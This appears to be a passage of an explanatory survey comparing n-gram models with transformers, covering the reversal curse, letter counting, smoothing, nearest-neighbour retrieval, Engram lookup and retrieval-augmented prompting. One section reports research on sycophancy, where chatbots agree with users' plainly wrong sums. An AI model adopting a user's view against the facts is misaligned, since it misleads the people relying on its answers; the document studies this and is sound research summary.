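A count table works in only one direction. If "Francisco" always follows "San", the entry for "San" makes "Francisco" likely, but the entry for "Francisco" doesn't make "San" any more likely. Transformers have a similar fault. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is".

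"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that put a person's name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 that put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

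The model hadn't learned the reversed fact at all. Given a description from the first group, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders made no difference. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lies in what the model stores during training, not in an inability to infer one statement from the other.

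Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name the parent 79% of the time, but when they reversed the questions it had answered correctly, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text and the model may have avoided questions about private people. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provides more direct evidence from ordinary training. It estimates how much a given training sentence would affect a given prediction. Reversing the order of a sentence greatly reduced its influence. The remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone, since deleting the rest of the fact didn't change it.

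Later experiments support the comparison with directional counts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of a sentence, which largely fixed the problem on some data sets. When they never hid the first name, the network never had to predict it, and accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three data sets tested this way. Even in the successful networks, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the network had stored two separate entries, though the analysis could have missed a complicated link between them. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found the same reversal failure for symmetric relations, which are worded the same way in both directions. This points to word order as the cause, rather than a failure to understand that "parent" is the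 reverse of "child".

Yet transformers can partly overcome the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training text that included "Alice's husband is Bob". A pretrained model with one billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. They proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer if the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are opposites. Training favours compact weights, and the most compact weights that fit both kinds of statement also encode the reversed fact. In an n-gram table, "The name of Alice is Alice" would not change the entry for "Bob".

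More training text reduces the reversal curse only slowly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, since most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes another explanation, that a network represents the same person inconsistently, so what it learns about the person in one role isn't available in the other.

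The gap is much smaller in recent chatbots. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could reproduce in their original context. Letting it reason first reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

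Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but can't always recall it. Their results also allow a simpler explanation. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. A model that has only learned the fact from Oasis to the club can check each band in that direction and pick the one that fits. Reasoning would help in the same way if the model lists candidates and checks them. A program could do this with n-gram counts, by comparing how strongly each candidate predicts the club.

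An n-gram table can fail when a single word changes, but Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings.

### Counting letters

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of individual letters, and has to have learned which letters each token contains. An n-gram model built on whole words doesn't receive individual letters either, but nobody used one to answer questions about spelling.

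DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the word out letter by letter, checked each letter and got the right answer. Writing the letters separately turns them into tokens the model can attend to, and keeping a running count lets it count over several steps instead of all at once.

Reasoning helps with both spelling and counting, so this success doesn't show which of them was the problem, and researchers disagreed about that for some time. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that unsuitable tokens cause errors even when a model writes out its reasoning. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) found that giving models single characters didn't help and rejected tokenization as the explanation. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in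 a word, which suggests that models have trouble with counting itself.

Whether tokenization explains a model's errors with letters seems to depend on the task. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on a large set of words. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found its last position only 32% of the time. Counting accuracy was barely correlated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05) and more strongly correlated with how many times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokenization mattered more for finding positions, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

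*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers split the random strings into shorter tokens, about 1.9 characters each, compared with 3.2 for the English words. Of the 25 statistically significant differences, 23 favoured the random strings. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the English words should have been easier, so tokenization probably matters.

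When the task was to give a word's length, accuracy without reasoning fell from 98% for English words of one token to 46% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so tokenization can't account for the whole fall. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it. The hardest task was to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words. The best of the eight open models, which had up to 32 billion weights, succeeded in under 7% of cases.

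### Agreeing with the user, contradicting the document

A chatbot is sycophantic when it adopts the user's view at the expense of accuracy. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave models sums that were obviously wrong. The models rejected these sums when the prompt didn't mention the user's view, but tended to agree with them when it said that the user did. In tests on matters of opinion, Google's larger PaLM models repeated the user's view more often than the smaller ones, and training the models to follow instructions also made them repeat it more often.

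The closest n-gram equivalent is a cache, which makes recently used words more likely. It raises the probability of "12" in the reply by the same amount whether the user writes that the answer is 12 or that it can't be 12. To agree with someone, a model has to keep track of what that person believes, and counts of recent words don't record that. The effect of instruction training also suggests that post-training is one cause, and n-gram models had no post-training.

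Chatbots also sometimes contradict a document in the prompt, which researchers call intrinsic hallucination. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on pairs of similar scientists, DeepSeek V3.2 still made some errors when the prompt contained both scientists' profiles, so missing facts can't explain those errors.

What a model learned in training may sometimes outweigh what the prompt states, as it did in the coin-flip experiment by Gupta and colleagues. In n-gram terms, this looks like a cache with too little weight. But a cache could learn about the coin only from a list of results, whereas a transformer can also use a sentence that states the bias, even if it doesn't always give that sentence enough weight. An ordinary n-gram model constantly contradicts the document because it uses only the last few words, a limit that transformers don't have.

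### Errors in good grammar

Kalai and colleagues note that trigram models regularly produced ungrammatical sentences. Chatbots rarely produce such sentences in English, which makes their remaining errors harder to notice. In n-gram text, the grammar often broke down where the model lacked data, as when smoothing inserted a random word, so readers could see that something had gone wrong.

A chatbot's training text provides much more evidence about grammar than about individual facts. It contains millions of sentences of the form "She was born on 15 June", but it may not contain the birthday of the person in question. The chatbot can therefore write a fluent sentence with the wrong date, and a reader who doesn't already know the birthday has to look it up to notice the error.

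## Do the remedies for n-gram models help transformers?

If a transformer's failure has the same cause as an n-gram model's, the remedy that worked for n-grams should reduce it. But a remedy can also fail because the network already does the same thing in its own way. Most of the experiments also measure perplexity, which counts every token equally. In "She was born on 15 June", a model that assigns higher probability to "born" and "on" can lower its perplexity and still get the date wrong. Evidence that a remedy improves prediction is therefore not enough to show that it reduces false statements.

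### Smoothing during training

Developers of neural networks already use a form of the oldest remedy, adding a small amount to every count, under the name of label smoothing. They add a penalty to the training loss that pulls each prediction slightly towards the uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely:

loss = usual loss + γ × KL(uniform, prediction)

KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, proved that for an n-gram model this is equivalent to additive smoothing. If the penalty counts once for each context, the probabilities that minimise the loss are

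P(word | context) = (c(context word) + γ ÷ V) ÷ (c(context) + γ)

which is add-α smoothing with α = γ/V. In the "drank" example, with its vocabulary of 10,000 words, γ = 2.5 gives α = 0.00025, and "tea" gets 0.40 as before. In practice, label smoothing applies the penalty at every token, so a context that occurs a thousand times incurs it a thousand times. The result is then interpolation with the uniform distribution at a fixed weight, and common contexts lose as large a share of their probability as rare ones.

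The same idea can bring better smoothing methods into a network's training loss, even though the network has no counts to adjust. Malagutti and colleagues smooth the counts from the training text with a method such as Katz's. They then identify which sequences gained probability and which lost it, and add a loss term for each group with its own strength. At full strength, the ideal network would reproduce the smoothed n-gram model and ignore the rest of its context. The strengths that worked best were between 0.01 and 0.5.

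They tested this on small transformers, using only bigram smoothing. The tasks were predicting text from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and translating German into English. BLEU rates a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human translation, so higher is better. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Smoothing | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147.1 | 32.9 |
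| Additive (with label smoothing) | 142.1 | 33.2 |
| Good–Turing | 141.9 | 33.4 |
| Jelinek–Mercer | 137.4 | 33.7 |
| Katz | 142.7 | 33.2 |
| Kneser–Ney | 142.3 | 33.4 |

Every smoothing method did better than no smoothing, so small transformers trained on little text have a problem that smoothing reduces. But additive smoothing alone achieved about half of the best improvement in perplexity, and Kneser–Ney, which performed best in every comparison among n-gram models, did not stand out here. Jelinek–Mercer had an extra setting to tune, which may have helped it. Chatbots train on vastly more text, and the experiment doesn't show whether smoothing would still help at that scale.

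Malagutti and colleagues didn't measure false statements, and there is little reason to expect smoothing to reduce them. Smoothing lowers perplexity by giving unseen text a more realistic share of the probability, but a model that generates freely produces invented facts from that share. Miao and Kearns reduced false records by making their bigram models overconfident, which is the opposite of smoothing. Truncated sampling also counteracts smoothing.

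### Borrowing from words with similar meanings

Classical smoothing borrows from shorter contexts. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, borrow from contexts with similar meanings:

smoothed P(word | context) = α₀ × P(word | context) + α₁ × P(word | neighbour 1) + … + αₘ × P(word | neighbour m)

The neighbours are the m contexts whose vectors are closest to the current context's vector, and the weights add up to 1. The theory behind the weights assumes that contexts with similar vectors have similar continuations. If a context has occurred n times and d different words can follow it, an estimate from its own data has an expected error of about d/(2n). Borrowing helps when the neighbour's probabilities differ from the true ones by less than this error, so rare contexts should borrow more than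 common ones.

Suppose "sipped" is a neighbour of "drank" with a weight of 0.25, and "water" follows "sipped" 20% of the time. The probability of "water" after "drank" then rises from Kneser–Ney's 0.0004 to about 0.05. If "be" never follows "sipped", its probability after "drank" falls. This corrects a fault in even Kneser–Ney smoothing, which ranked "drank be" above "drank water".

Balasundaram and colleagues tested bigram models on WikiText-103, which has about 100 million words of Wikipedia text. Using 50 neighbours per word reduced perplexity from about 700 to 520 with additive smoothing, but only from about 310 to 295 with Kneser–Ney. With tokens and vectors from GPT-2, perplexity with Kneser–Ney fell from about 164 to 160.

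Here neural methods help n-gram models by supplying the vectors. The researchers didn't smooth a transformer. A transformer already shares evidence between contexts with similar vectors, and for arbitrary facts such as birthplaces, that sharing can itself cause errors.

### Mixing in stored text

Nearest-neighbour language models revive Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer over a collection of text. For every token, they stored the token itself and the vector the network had computed for its context. To make a prediction, the program finds the stored contexts whose vectors are closest to the current one (1,024 of them in the main experiments) and weights each by e^(−distance). A token's share of the total weight is its nearest-neighbour probability, P_kNN, which the program mixes with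 the network's own prediction:

P(token | context) = λ × P_kNN(token | context) + (1 − λ) × P_network(token | context)

Suppose the three closest contexts to "the camel drank" are "the horse drank", at distance 1, and "the goat sipped" and "the vicar drank", both at distance 2. The first two came before "water" and the third before "tea". The weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so P_kNN is 79% for "water". If the network alone gives "water" 10% and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 27%.

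On WikiText-103, this lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the stored text was the network's own training text. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model lowered it by only about 0.2, so nearly all of the benefit came from matching similar contexts rather than identical ones. (Infini-gram later gained much more from exact matches in a far larger text.) Searching more text also worked better than training on it. A network trained on 100 million tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73 when it could search three billion, while one trained on all three billion reached 15.17.

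The improvement in prediction didn't lead to better writing. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested a small GPT-2 model whose perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with stored text. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia passages, and preferred the version without stored text 51% of the time. Stored text also didn't help the model mention the people and places in the real continuation, which is a rough check for invented ones.

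Mixing made 42% of the actual next tokens more probable and the other 58% less probable. Perplexity can still fall because the gains can be much larger than the losses. With λ = 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability, but an improbable token can become many times more probable. If 42% of tokens doubled in probability and the rest lost a fifth, perplexity would fall by 15%, which is about the drop in this experiment. But a model that writes freely has to choose a token at every step, including the steps where the mixture is worse. The predictions from the stored text also became less certain as the output grew longer, possibly because the search relied increasingly on text the model had written itself.

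### Do stored examples help with rare words and facts?

Khandelwal and colleagues thought their method helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found the reverse when they sorted the target tokens by how often they occurred in the stored text. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences, P_kNN was lower on average than the network's own probability, and the gap was widest for tokens with fewer than 1,000. The method has its own sparsity problem, because most rare tokens were not among the retrieved neighbours and so had a P_kNN of zero.

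Stored text does help with rare words in grammar tests. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, checked whether models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. On sentences with relative clauses, stored text raised the accuracy of GPT-2's largest version from 41% to 70% for rare words and from 89% to 95% for common ones. The gap between rare and common words also narrowed for subject–verb agreement and for questions, but it never closed. They report that Syntactic Smoothing, an earlier remedy applied during training, also left a substantial gap.

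The benefit depended mainly on retrieving sentences with the same structure. Similar meaning alone rarely helped. This may explain why the two studies differ, since a sentence about other people can show which verb form to use but can't supply a rare name it doesn't contain.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested factual questions directly in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. Searching stored text lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights from 10.63 to 9.74 on Wikipedia articles. But the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, fell from 23.2 to 22.5, and the scores of two newer models barely changed. For a question about an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*, the search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* and ignored the other condition, much as a model does when one part of a question overshadows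 another.

Poor search was only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues also tested a version in which the correct answer was always among the neighbours. For Llama 3, the perplexity of the correct answers to Natural Questions fell from 113 to 9, but the score rose only from 23.6 to 46.4, because a correct answer can become much more probable and still remain less probable than a wrong one.

### N-gram lookup inside the network

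A transformer has to work out from separate tokens that "Princess of Wales" is a title, and may use several layers to do so. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, added a component called Engram that looks up such phrases.

At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". A fixed formula, known as a hash, converts each sequence into a row number in a table, where the row holds a learned vector. Because there are far more possible sequences than rows, different sequences sometimes share a row. Engram therefore looks up each sequence in eight tables with different hashes, so that two sequences rarely share all their rows. It then decides how much of the result to use:

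gate = σ(h · k ÷ √d)

Here h is the network's current vector for the position, k is a vector computed from the table entries, and d is the number of components in each vector. The function σ (sigma) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds the result to its own vector. Because h also reflects earlier tokens, the gate can nearly shut when the phrase doesn't fit the context. In examples the researchers inspected, the gate opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

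The comparison was unusually well controlled. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers built the Engram model by cutting the selectable experts from 72 to 55 to make room for 5.7 billion weights of Engram tables. Both models had 26.7 billion weights in total, used 3.8 billion for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

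| Test | Without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Prediction improved only slightly, with perplexity on new text about 1% lower. Reasoning improved more than factual recall, which is surprising because the lookup is a memory. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the lookup saving the model work. The vectors in the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the baseline, so more layers remained for harder processing. After further training on long texts, the Engram model was also better at finding several scattered items in a long document (97% against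 84%), possibly because attention had less local processing to do.

When the researchers switched the tables off, the Engram model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, so its recall of facts had evidently come to depend on the tables. The drop doesn't show that the tables let the model recall many more facts, because it had never learned to work without them, and the baseline, which had no tables, did nearly as well as the intact model.

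A larger version, with 18.5 billion weights in its tables, scored 21.2 on PopQA and 51.8 on TriviaQA. This fits the theory that limited memory causes some factual errors, although this model was also larger overall. The old trade-off over context length reappeared in a smaller model with a fixed table size, where adding four-token sequences made prediction slightly worse, probably because they took space from more common, shorter ones.

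Cheng and colleagues didn't measure hallucination. Their factual tests count correct answers and don't distinguish false answers from admissions of ignorance, so even the improvement on TriviaQA doesn't show that the model hallucinated less.

### Putting documents in the prompt

Retrieval gives a chatbot outside evidence, much as the recording did for an n-gram model in a speech recogniser. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. If this reduces false answers, some of those answers must have occurred because the model lacked the relevant facts or couldn't recall them.

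Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, compared models with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether a given response contains invented information, retrieval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 54% to 65% for answers to questions, but only from 57% to 59% for dialogue. How well a model spots false statements may differ from how often it makes them. When the models had to answer questions themselves, retrieval had mixed results.

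| Questions | Mistral 7B alone | With passages | Llama 2 7B alone | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.6 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 14.6 |
| WebQA | 29.3 | 24.9 | 32.1 | 36.7 |
| TriviaQA | 57.7 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.1 | 35.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| HotpotQA | 21.0 | 29.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |

On four of the five sets, retrieval helped one model and hurt the other. Both used the same encyclopedia and search method, so the difference must lie largely in how each model used the passages. In one example, the passages contained the right answer, but other details in them misled the model. Wei and colleagues included retrieval mainly to compare it with their own method, a small network that learns to imitate nearest-neighbour search, so they may not have tuned retrieval as carefully as their own method. Both models are also old now.

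Newer models do far better when the prompt contains exactly the right information. In Hu and colleagues' test on pairs of similar scientists, adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt removed nearly all the errors. The researchers supplied those profiles themselves, whereas an ordinary search may return the wrong passage or one that contains mistakes. A search also can't find a fact that no document records, such as what most people had for lunch last Tuesday, so the chatbot still has to say that it doesn't know.
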